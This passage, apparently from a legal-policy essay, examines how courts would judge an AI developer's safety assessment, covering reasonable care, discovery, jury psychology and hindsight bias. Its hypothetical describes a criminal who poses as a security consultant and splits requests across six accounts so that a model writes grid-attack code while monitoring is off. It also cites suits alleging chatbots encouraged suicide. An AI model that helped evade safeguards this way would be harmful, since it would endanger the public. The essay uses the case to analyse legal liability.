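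### Importers as a precedent

American importers have assessed their own goods under a duty of reasonable care since 1993. Each importer declares what its goods are, their tariff category and their value, and pays duty on that basis. Before then, the customs agency was ultimately responsible for accuracy, and many importers left the matter to a customs broker, as Smiszek recalls from a long career in corporate trade compliance in *Twenty-Five Years of Reasonable Care Under US Customs Law*. Importers must now also keep their records and produce them on request. Crowell & Moring's *Customs 101* gives the period as five years for each importation, which is generally the longest the statute allows.

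The U.S. Customs Service's *Reasonable Care Checklist* (1997) reported a general consensus that a "black and white" definition of reasonable care was impossible, and offered questions instead. These included whether a knowledgeable person had reviewed the paperwork, whether the importer had given its outside expert complete information, and whether it could produce the supporting documents if asked. When commenters pointed out that reasonable care also involves an importer's procedures, the agency added questions about those. It stressed that the list was not binding and created no presumption of negligence.

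Courts have mostly penalized importers for failing to check. In a 2001 case, the owner of Golden Ship Trading certified that Chinese clothing came from the Dominican Republic. She had relied on the exporter and her broker, but the court held that she still had to verify the origin herself. The chemical distributor Univar bought saccharin from a Taiwanese supplier despite several signs that it came from China and so was subject to extra duties. After the court ruled in 2018 that Univar had not shown reasonable care, the company settled for $62.5 million, the largest recovery under the customs penalty statute. An AI developer that relies on an outside evaluator's report without reading it, or doesn't investigate a worrying log entry, is in much the same position.

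An importer's records matter so much because the importer carries part of the burden of proof. Under the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties*, the government must prove that a false statement or omission occurred, and the importer must then prove that negligence did not cause it. An importer without records will usually lose. A developer sued for negligence does not carry that burden, so it has less reason to keep good records.

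Customs law also reduces penalties for importers that report their own mistakes. An importer that negligently underpays $50,000 in duty can owe a penalty of up to twice that amount, or four times for gross negligence, but never more than the goods are worth. If it reports the error before it learns of a formal investigation and pays the duty, the penalty cannot exceed the interest on that duty. An AI statute could similarly reduce the penalty for a developer that reports a flaw in its own assessment.

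The precedent has limits. A tariff category has an official answer, and an importer can ask the agency for a ruling in advance, but nobody can give an AI developer a similar ruling on whether its biology test is good enough. Even with advance rulings available, importers have complained that the standard is unclear. According to Smiszek, the customs lawyer Sandra Liss Friedman worried that guidance issued in 2007 implied an importer had taken reasonable care only if it reached the same conclusion as the agency. Under that reading, a careful company that got the answer wrong would be negligent.

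### How the record reaches a court

A developer that is sued may have to give the other side its assessment record. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, the federal rules let a party demand any unprivileged material that bears on a claim or defense, if the request is proportionate to the case. This covers drafts, emails and chat messages as well as the finished assessment.

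Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. It does not protect the facts they discuss, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so a company cannot hide a test result by sending it to its lawyers. When a document serves both legal and business purposes, the Ninth Circuit asks which was primary. A company writes a release assessment mainly to decide whether to release the model, which is a business purpose even if a lawyer chaired the assessment meeting. A separate protection covers material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but not documents it would have written anyway.

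Some companies have argued for a further privilege covering candid self-criticism, saying that nobody will write honestly if plaintiffs can read the result. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply such a privilege to a cruise company's routine safety reviews from before an accident. It reasoned that companies have many other reasons to conduct these reviews, including avoiding lawsuits.

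A company can also lose its privilege by relying on its lawyers' advice as a defense. Optrex, an importer of liquid crystal displays, told the customs agency that it had taken reasonable care by consulting its counsel, its broker and the agency itself, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *United States v. Optrex Am., Inc* (2006). The court had ruled in 2004 that this defense made the lawyers' advice discoverable, according to Barnes Richardson's *CIT Decision Finds Importer Negligent For Failing To Exercise Reasonable Care*. In a 1997 letter, the lawyers had recommended a different tariff category, but Optrex had not followed that advice. In its 2008 decision, the court considered whether Optrex had enough notice of the correct category and had responded with reasonable care. It found Optrex negligent and gave the letter considerable weight.

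An AI developer that tells a jury its lawyers approved a release could have to disclose and explain everything else they wrote about it. It is safer to keep legal advice in separate documents and to write the assessment assuming that a plaintiff will read it.

### Destroyed evidence and the OpenAI order

A company may normally delete files on a routine schedule unless a statute tells it to keep them. Once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, however, it must preserve whatever is relevant. Under the federal rules, if a party loses electronic evidence because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, the judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may tell jurors to presume that it was unfavorable or decide the case against that party. California's standard jury instructions also let jurors infer that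 evidence was unfavorable to a party that intentionally concealed or destroyed it.

A court applied this rule to Google in the antitrust suit brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Google had let employees decide whether to save their internal chats, which were otherwise deleted after a day. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic. Staff at AI companies also discuss test results in chat, so a developer that keeps a careful formal record but lets the related chats be deleted may face the same instruction.

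A court can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in the copyright suits brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The publishers wanted evidence of how the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users. The duty to save new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved. A plaintiff in a misuse case would want the same kind of logs, to show what the model had told an attacker and whether anyone at the company had noticed.

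### Jurors and written trade-offs

An honest record will show that the company weighed the risk to other people against the cost of reducing it. Negligence law expects this weighing, but there is some evidence that jurors punish it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) with almost 500 adults eligible for jury service. They read about a car maker whose vehicles had a defect that caused fatal fires, and decided whether it should pay punitive damages and how much. In some versions the company had not analyzed the costs and benefits of a safer design, while in others it had found that the design would cost more than the value it placed on the lives saved.

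The analysis did not help the company, even when it had been done responsibly. Awards also rose with the value the company had placed on a life, even though a higher value justifies more precautions and so reflects more care. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors treat the company's number as a starting point and feel that the award must exceed it to send a message. If he is right, a developer that valued each life at $13 million, as the Department of Transportation has done, could face a larger award than one that used $1 million.

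Critics have questioned how far such experiments apply to real trials. The law professor Neil Vidmar argued in 2004 that mock-jury research on punitive damages, to which Viscusi contributed, left out much of what happens in a courtroom. Participants who read a short summary do not hear witnesses or listen to the company's lawyers explain its reasoning. The Supreme Court declined to rely on this research in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) because Exxon had partly funded it. Neither objection shows the result is wrong, and the Pinto verdict suggests that jurors' anger at such trade-offs is real.

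Another reading of the result is that jurors object more to the decision to go ahead than to the calculation behind it. Cass Sunstein has suggested that people follow a moral rule of thumb against knowingly causing death. A company that calculated the deaths and went ahead appears to break that rule, while one that never looked seems merely careless. The car maker in Viscusi's experiment always left the defect in place, so the experiment shows little about how jurors would treat a company whose analysis led it to add a filter and restrict a release.

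Ford's memo on fuel-tank fires, the best-known document of this kind, was widely misunderstood. It compared the cost of a design change with deaths valued at about $200,000 each. Gary Schwartz pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, took the value from the regulators' own figures, and was analysing fires after rollovers, not the rear-end collisions for which the Pinto became notorious. A developer can reduce the risk of a similar misreading by putting the purpose, scope and source of each figure on the same page as the figure.

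### Whether to write less

An assessment that names a danger proves that the company knew of it, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to write as little as possible. State law does little to counter this advice, since the only material SB 53 and RAISE require a company to keep is what it redacted.

The advice not to write an assessment is weaker than it looks, mainly because the evidence will exist anyway. Engineers will still have discussed the ambiguous biology trial in emails and chat, and discovery will produce those messages. The jury would then read an engineer's worry without the considered answer that followed it. Witnesses would have to reconstruct their reasons from memory, and jurors would have good grounds to suspect them of making those reasons up. A company with no file would also find it hard to show that a confident public statement about its model was reasonable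 when made, as SB 53's exception for good-faith statements requires.

A developer cannot meet a standard of reasonable assurance without a record of its assessment, because it has to point to evidence that justifies its confidence. Under reasonable care, a company with a thin record could still win a lawsuit, particularly if the plaintiff cannot show what a better assessment would have found.

Writing less avoids careless remarks that a lawyer could read aloud, but training staff to write precisely is a better way to avoid them. When recording trade-offs, a developer can state the expected harm in deaths and injuries as well as dollars. It can also list what users would lose from a delay, such as researchers' access to a useful tool, separately from its own lost revenue. Jurors would probably find users' losses easier to accept as a reason not to delay, and a company that finds only lost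 revenue in its file should reconsider the decision.

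## How a court would judge an assessment

Most injury suits settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so few juries will rule on a developer's assessment. But settlements roughly track what the two sides expect a court to do, so a company still needs to know how a trial would go.

A hypothetical California company releases a new model in 2027. Its testers have found that the model can break into weakly defended computer networks, so the company adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. The testers never get past the filter in 10,000 attempts. The company also promises, in its published safety framework, a monitoring system to catch people who split an attack among several accounts.

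In January 2028 a criminal posing as a security consultant uses six accounts to get the model to find a flaw in an electric utility's control software and write code that exploits it. The attack destroys $600 million of equipment and cuts off power for four days in freezing weather. Sixty people die or are seriously injured. One of them, Daniel Ortiz, suffers brain damage when his home ventilator stops. The monitoring system had been off for three weeks while engineers upgraded it.

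Ortiz sues for negligence, and California's Attorney General sues under SB 53 because the company did not follow its framework. No law in force requires reasonable assurance, so for comparison, suppose the state had also enacted the June 2024 version of SB 1047, which still used that standard.

| | Ortiz, for negligence | Attorney General, under SB 53 | Attorney General, under the June 2024 text |
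|---|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must prove | The company owed Ortiz a duty and was careless | The company did not follow its framework | The company's protocol did not provide reasonable assurance |
| Must the breach have caused harm? | Yes | No | Not for penalties |
| Who decides the facts | A jury | Unsettled, perhaps a judge | Probably a jury |
| What the plaintiff can win | Compensation, and perhaps punitive damages | Up to $1 million per violation, for the state | Penalties, court orders and damages for the victims |

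All three plaintiffs have to show that their version of the facts is more likely true than not. To win punitive damages, Ortiz would need clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard. The Attorney General has the easiest case to prove under SB 53, because the company's own logs show that the promised system was off. A jury might not hear that case, because in 2020 the California Supreme Court held that judges, not juries, try the state's penalty suits under the unfair competition law, and a court might treat SB 53 the same way.

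### Whether the company owed a duty

The company would first ask the judge to dismiss Ortiz's suit. In ruling on that request, the judge would assume that Ortiz's allegations are true and decide whether they amount to a legal claim. The company would argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal. Law360 reports that OpenAI has made a similar argument in the Florida State University shooting case. The Attorney General would not face this argument because a statute creates the duty.

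A California judge can accept that a harm was foreseeable and still find no duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers have no duty to keep workers from infecting their families with COVID-19. The court agreed that such infections were foreseeable but thought that a duty would lead to so many lawsuits that it would burden employers, the courts and the community too heavily.

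*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, cites that decision in suggesting that judges should perhaps dismiss many claims about AI misuse early. The concern is that developers facing a jury over every misuse would withhold abilities that mostly do good. For example, the skill that finds a flaw in a utility's software also lets the utility repair it. Ramakrishnan would still allow a claim against a developer that left out readily available monitoring and so missed clear signs of a suicidal user's distress. Ortiz's complaint is similar, since he objects that the company switched off a system it had already built. Requiring the company to keep that system running would not deprive anyone of a useful model.

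An early ruling in a chatbot case also favors Ortiz. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida held in 2025 that releasing the chatbot had created a foreseeable risk of harm, which was enough to establish a duty at that stage. But the case did not involve a crime by a third party, and the ruling does not bind California courts.

Owners of shops that closed during the outage would have a weaker claim, since they lost only money. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial harm when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer. This might help the shop owners if the model had carried out the attack by itself, but it is less clear that the extended duty would cover a model writing code for a criminal.

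### Expert witnesses

Jurors cannot tell from everyday experience whether a company tested and monitored a model properly, so Ortiz needs expert witnesses. The judge decides which of them the jury may hear. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have asked whether an expert's method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it. A 2023 amendment to the federal rule made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

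California judges exclude speculative expert opinions. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants sued the university over a failed clinical trial. Its expert compared the company with the largest firms in the industry and estimated lost profits that could exceed $1 billion. The California Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that the jury should not hear the estimate. California courts also require that scientists generally accept a new scientific technique before a party can rely on it.

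Ortiz's expert could meet these tests by recreating the attack on the same version of the model, with and without the monitoring system, and reporting how often the attack succeeded. The expert would have more trouble defending an estimate of how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe, since nobody has a tested method for making one. A prudent company might well have made such an estimate when choosing its precautions, but the judge might not let the jury hear one offered as scientific proof.

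Ortiz may struggle to recruit even experts who do not work for AI companies. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of AI companies founded many of the leading independent testing organizations, and that some of them probably still own shares in those companies. These organizations also depend on AI companies for access to models, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

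A shortage of good evidence has different effects under the two standards. Under reasonable care, Ortiz would probably lose if the judge excluded every expert. Under the June 2024 text, which required reasonable assurance, the Attorney General would only have to show that the company's evidence was weak, so a ruling that the company's own risk estimates were too speculative for a jury to hear would help the Attorney General's case.

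### Reaching a jury without an expert

Ramakrishnan proposes a way around the problem for some plaintiffs. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the plaintiff could go to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Examples are a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and one that agrees with a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, after which he kills her.

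The proposal extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what the warehouse workers had done wrong, but the court ruled for him because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone is careless.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violated a clear expectation of safety, or whether it acted against its developer's intentions. In the milder version of the rule, the jury may infer carelessness from the malfunction but does not have to. In the stronger version, the developer has to prove that it took reasonable care. The stronger version resembles reasonable assurance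 in that the developer loses if the evidence is unclear. But the developer could still win by proving that it took reasonable care, even if its evidence of safety was weak.

Ramakrishnan expects that most victims of such malfunctions could eventually find evidence of carelessness. But the search costs money, which lowers what a company will offer in settlement and may discourage people from suing at all.

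One objection to letting plaintiffs rely on the malfunction alone is that they would have less reason to investigate, and their investigations benefit the public. Lawyers suing car makers, for example, have uncovered defects that led to recalls. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly helps others, and that plaintiffs would still have reason to look for bad conduct because it can bring punitive damages.

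The inference from malfunction to carelessness is also weaker for a chatbot than for a barrel. Suppose a model holds a billion conversations a month, and its developer has carefully reduced dangerous replies to 1 in 100 million conversations. The model would still give about ten dangerous replies a month, so one such reply would not show carelessness. The jury would need an expert to explain how often the model fails and how low a careful developer could get the rate. The inference is stronger when a model encourages the same user for weeks, because a careful developer should have noticed. The milder version also leaves the developer free to show the jury its failure rate.

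The rule would probably not help Ortiz. The criminal disguised his requests, and the model did what looked like useful work for someone who seemed to be a security consultant. Ortiz could argue that the public expects a model never to write code to attack a power grid, but a judge may well see this as misuse rather than malfunction.

### What the jury is told

If the case goes to trial, California jurors answer written questions about whether the company was negligent, whether its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, how much money would compensate Ortiz, and how to divide the fault among everyone responsible. Nine of the twelve jurors must agree on each answer, but not necessarily the same nine.

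The standard jury instruction on reasonable care does not mention tests, filters or safety frameworks. The judge would also tell jurors that they may reject an expert's opinion and may consider customary practice. Ortiz's lawyer would ask for California's instruction that people must be extremely careful with things that are dangerous in themselves. The company would object that a general-purpose model is nothing like dynamite, since people mostly use it for harmless work.

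The jurors would then have to decide whether it was careless to switch off the monitoring for three weeks. The company would say the upgrade was necessary. Ortiz would reply that, during the upgrade, the company could have kept the old system running or restricted the model's help with security work.

His case would be harder if the monitoring had worked and no known precaution could have stopped the attack. Weil, who advocates strict liability, argues that negligence law does not cover that situation because the jury cannot name a precaution the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing the model can itself be careless. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges sometimes stop juries from second-guessing risky activities that society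 accepts, such as driving the long way home for the view. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would do the same for releasing a dangerous AI system.

### SB 1047's proposed jury instructions

SB 1047 would have given jurors more guidance. In the June 2024 text, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the proposed Frontier Model Division had to draft instructions for suits over the bill's safety duties and submit them to the Judicial Council, which could adopt or ignore them. The division had to consider:

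- how rigorous and detailed the protocol was that the developer had faithfully followed;
- how it compared with the protocols of similar developers;
- the quality of the safeguards and tests for the relevant risk;
- how far the developer had complied with the protocol, and whether full compliance might plausibly have prevented the harm;
- how carefully the developer had investigated and measured the risks, "insofar as reasonably possible given the state-of-the-art".

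These factors fit reasonable care better than reasonable assurance. The second lets a developer defend itself by pointing to what its competitors do, and the last excuses it for not measuring what nobody could measure. A jury that followed such instructions might have found for a careful company with weak evidence, even though the protocol was supposed to provide assurance. The final bill, which did use reasonable care, listed four similar factors.

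### Judging assurance without an agency

In the Attorney General's suit under the June 2024 text, the court would have to decide whether the company's protocol provided reasonable assurance. The filter had stopped all 10,000 test attempts, so by the 3/*n* rule, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate was about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, 300 of a million criminal attempts could get through, so the protocol also depended on the monitoring system. The court would then judge whether the filter and monitoring together justified high confidence.

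In the nuclear cases, an expert regulator had already answered that kind of question. A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two scientists or engineers, heard the Oyster Creek witnesses and made findings, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed. The federal appeals court only had to decide whether the commission's decision had adequate support. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies about what ambiguous statutes mean, but it did not end deference to their factual findings.

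There is no such regulator for AI, so the jury or trial judge would have to weigh the evidence directly. The appeals court would then defer to the jury, which has no expertise in AI. Two juries in different counties could hear the same evidence about the same model and reach opposite verdicts, and both could stand.

Jurors would also have to deal with two levels of confidence at once, because the Attorney General would have to show that the evidence more likely than not failed to justify high confidence. Even if they agreed that the evidence justified 98 percent confidence, they would still have to decide whether that was high enough when the danger was a regional blackout. The bill gave no figure, and jurors would have no detailed rules like those for nuclear plants to rely on.

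Federal and California rules allow judges to appoint a neutral expert to help them evaluate an assessment, though few do. A framework with numerical limits would also help, because a court could compare the test results with the limits. But the company would have chosen the limits, so the comparison would not show whether they were strict enough.

Reasonable care raises fewer of these problems because jurors can judge whether leaving the monitoring off was sensible without first deciding how safe the model was.

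### When a company breaks or obeys a statute

In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence. Ortiz would have to show that the company violated a statute, that the violation caused his injury, and that the statute was meant to prevent this kind of harm and protect people like him. The company could then rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

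SB 53 requires the company to comply with its own framework, and the company did not. Ortiz could therefore ask for the presumption even though only the Attorney General can sue for the violation itself. The company would answer that the Legislature never told it to monitor accounts, and that a promise in its own document is not a legal standard of care. No court has settled this question.

Courts in the three states with frontier AI laws could each treat the same broken promise differently. In New York, an unexcused violation of a state safety statute is generally negligence in itself. In Illinois, it is evidence of negligence that a jury may weigh against other evidence.

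Obeying a statute usually helps a company less than breaking one hurts it. If the framework had never promised monitoring, the company would have had a complete defense to the claim that it broke its framework, but Ortiz could still have argued that a careful company would have monitored its users. Occasionally, obeying the law is enough. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child developed a severe illness after taking aspirin, and his mother could not read the English warning. Federal and state law required only English labels, and the California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not also have to provide a warning in Spanish. An AI company would have trouble relying on that case, because SB 53 sets no level of safety. Its legislative findings, like New York's, also state that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

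If the June 2024 text were law, Ortiz could argue that the company's lack of reasonable assurance was a violation that created a presumption of negligence. That would bring the stricter standard into private suits. But the company could rebut the presumption by showing that it had made a reasonable effort to comply, so the parties would probably end up arguing about reasonable care anyway.

### Causation and the criminal

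Ortiz still has to show that the company's carelessness caused his injury, meaning that the attack would not have happened if the monitoring had been on. Showing that the criminal used the model is not enough, because the company may have been entitled to release it.

Suppose that in the company's drills before the upgrade, the system caught 12 of 20 employees who posed as attackers. That suggests a 60 percent chance that it would have caught the criminal, so a jury could find that the company's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. If the system had caught only 8 of 20, the chance would be 40 percent, and the jury would probably have to find for the company. A system that stops 40 percent of such attacks is still well worth having, so the company would have been careless but would pay nothing. Ortiz would then have to argue that a careful company would have built a better system.

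Causation might be easier to prove under reasonable assurance. Under that standard, a company without enough evidence of safety should not have released the model, and a criminal could not have used it without the release. The company could reply that more testing would have supplied that evidence and led to the same release. It could also argue, under either standard, that the criminal would have used a competitor's model.

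The Attorney General does not need to prove any of this under SB 53, but it would have mattered for most penalties under the final version of SB 1047.

The company would also argue that the criminal, not the company, caused the blackout. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which a third party's misuse relieves the defendant of liability only if it was unforeseeable. They think the industry's own warnings make serious misuse foreseeable. California's jury instruction similarly requires the company to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would take advantage of the situation to commit this type of crime. That would be very difficult for a company that had built a filter against such attacks and promised to watch for people who split them among accounts. The company also could not argue that the AI acted autonomously, because a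 2025 California law, AB 316, bars that defense.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury divided fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida bent down to pick up a dropped phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

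The jury decided claims of defective design and inadequate warnings, not ordinary negligence. But it awarded punitive damages, which Florida allows only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so it must also have judged Tesla's conduct harshly. The driver was careless, and jurors might put more of the blame on a criminal who attacked a power grid.

Even a small share of the fault could be expensive in California, where each defendant is liable for all of the economic losses but only for its own share of the suffering. Suppose the jury awards Ortiz $10 million for medical care and lost earnings and $10 million for suffering, and assigns 30 percent of the fault to the company and 70 percent to the criminal. If the criminal cannot pay, the company owes $10 million plus $3 million, or $13 million.

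### Where the real cases stand

No reported decision has yet determined whether a frontier developer took reasonable care in assessing a model. The parties in *Garcia* and four related cases against Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered breach.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the closest case to a test of a safety assessment. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to their complaint, which Ramakrishnan summarizes, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more testing time. If the evidence supports this, the jury would not need much technical knowledge to see the problem. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Several other suits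 over suicides and killings contain similar allegations.

Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 in California now includes many of the private suits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Early rulings there on duty and expert testimony could therefore affect many families at once.

State officials have mostly taken a different route. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, although the attorneys general also accuse the company of insufficient testing. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character Technologies also alleges deceptive and dangerous practices.

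A deception claim comes closer to reasonable assurance than a negligence claim, because it can depend on whether the company had evidence for what it said. Federal regulators have long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their factual statements, and many states look to federal practice when they apply their own consumer laws. As under SB 53, however, a company can avoid liability by hedging its statements.

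Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and product liability, according to the Generative AI Newsletter. In September the state sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on November 12, 2026, to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, and no court had ruled on it as of the day after filing, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The suit has therefore produced no ruling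 on duty or breach, and it may never produce one, because neither theory requires the plaintiffs to prove negligence.

The nonprofits face several other obstacles. Under the unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can qualify by spending resources to counter the practice it is suing over. The complaint calls developing superintelligence unlawful, but no statute expressly forbids it. The complaint also quotes executives' warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". These warnings would help a plaintiff like Ortiz show that a harm was foreseeable, but they do not show that a company broke a law.

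Government plaintiffs also have an advantage in seeking orders like these. If a California agency shows that it will probably prove a violation of a statute that authorizes injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, whereas the nonprofits would have to persuade the judge of that.

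## Hindsight bias in judging an assessment

Anyone who judges an assessment after a disaster knows the outcome, which its writers did not. According to The Jury Expert (2013), a journal for trial consultants, jurors almost always learn of the bad outcome before they hear the evidence. The jurors in Daniel Ortiz's suit would therefore already know about the blackout when they had to decide how likely such an attack had looked in 2027. Psychologists have found that people do this badly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once they know it happened.

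### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. He gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. Some students did not learn how the event had ended. The others read an extra sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

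In one group, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, and students who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that ending 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among the uninformed students. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who had been told an outcome gave it a higher chance, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This roughly doubled the odds, with the largest increases for outcomes that had seemed least likely.

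Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they had not known the ending, which is what a judge asks of jurors. Their estimates were still about 9 points too high. Students who tried to guess the answers of people who did not know the ending did little better.

Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, lists one success, in which Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The catalog also lists a third attempt, which failed, but its title suggests that it may be part of the Brazilian project.

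Many experiments besides this one have found hindsight bias. Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, counted nearly 130 experiments with different methods and subjects, and reported that every published test had found the bias. Researchers often don't publish experiments that find no effect, so that record probably exaggerates the effect, and the existence of the bias is better established than its size.

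### The drawbridge trial

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight changes judgments of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city employed a bridge operator while boats were running, and the students had to decide whether it also needed one in winter, when the river usually froze. An operator would cost $100,000 a year. Without one, ice or a loose barge could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood that did $1 million in damage. The instructions applied the cost formula from *Carroll Towing*, under which the operator was a reasonable precaution if the chance of a preventable flood was more than 10 percent a year.

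Some participants heard the case as a planning hearing, before the city had decided. Others heard it as a lawsuit brought by the owner of a flooded bakery, after the city had not hired an operator and a barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter. Six witnesses gave essentially the same evidence in both versions. A meteorologist said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter in ten years, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years. The judge in the lawsuit told participants to consider only what the city could have known when it made its decision.

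| Version | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Lawsuit, after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Lawsuit, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Three quarters of the people at the hearing rejected the precaution, but most of the people at the trial thought the city had been negligent for not taking it.

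The experiment has several limits, most of which Kamin and Rachlinski discuss. The participants were students who decided alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. People who hear a lawsuit may also look for someone to blame, however likely they think the flood was. Participants in the lawsuits estimated a higher chance of a flood overall, which suggests hindsight bias. But those who held the city liable put it at 17.8 percent on average, only slightly above the 15.9 percent given by those at the hearing who wanted the operator. Some participants in the lawsuits may have decided who should win and then chosen a number above or below 10 percent to match.

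It is also possible that the hearing's estimate was too low, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized. The trial's estimate would then be more accurate but still unfair to the city, since negligence law judges defendants by what looked reasonable beforehand.

### Judges

A judge might decide some AI cases without a jury, perhaps including a state's suit under SB 53. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) had federal magistrate judges read about a prisoner whom a trial court had penalized for making claims in a lawsuit that he knew were baseless. Each judge read one of three results of the prisoner's appeal, then picked the result they thought had been most likely. Guthrie (2007) reports in *Misjudging* that 81.5 percent of the judges who read that the appeal court upheld the penalty picked that result. Only 27.8 percent of those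 who read that the court threw out the penalty thought it had been most likely to uphold it, as did 40.4 percent of those who read that it ordered a lighter one.

The same three researchers later studied rulings on probable cause for a search, which is roughly a reasonable belief that it will turn up evidence of a crime. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011), 900 state and federal judges decided whether police had probable cause, some before the search and others after learning what the police had found. Knowing the result distorted the judges' estimates of what the search was likely to find, but the two groups ruled similarly. By contrast, participants in *Search and Reflect* (Marshall, Brank and Groscup, 2024) were more likely to find probable cause once they knew the result. The judges may have resisted hindsight bias in their rulings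 because they often decide probable cause and have many precedents to guide them. They have no such experience with safety assessments of AI models.

### What hindsight does to a developer's defense

Ortiz's case depends on the three weeks when the company's monitoring system was off. Suppose the evidence available in 2027 put the chance of such an attack at 1 in 2,000 a year, and the company could have kept the old system running during the upgrade for $200,000. The loss was $1.38 billion, counting $600 million of destroyed equipment and the Department of Transportation's $13 million for each of the sixty people killed or seriously injured.

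The risk during three weeks is 3/52 of the yearly risk, and the company's drills suggested that the system would catch 60 percent of such attackers. The expected saving from keeping it on was therefore

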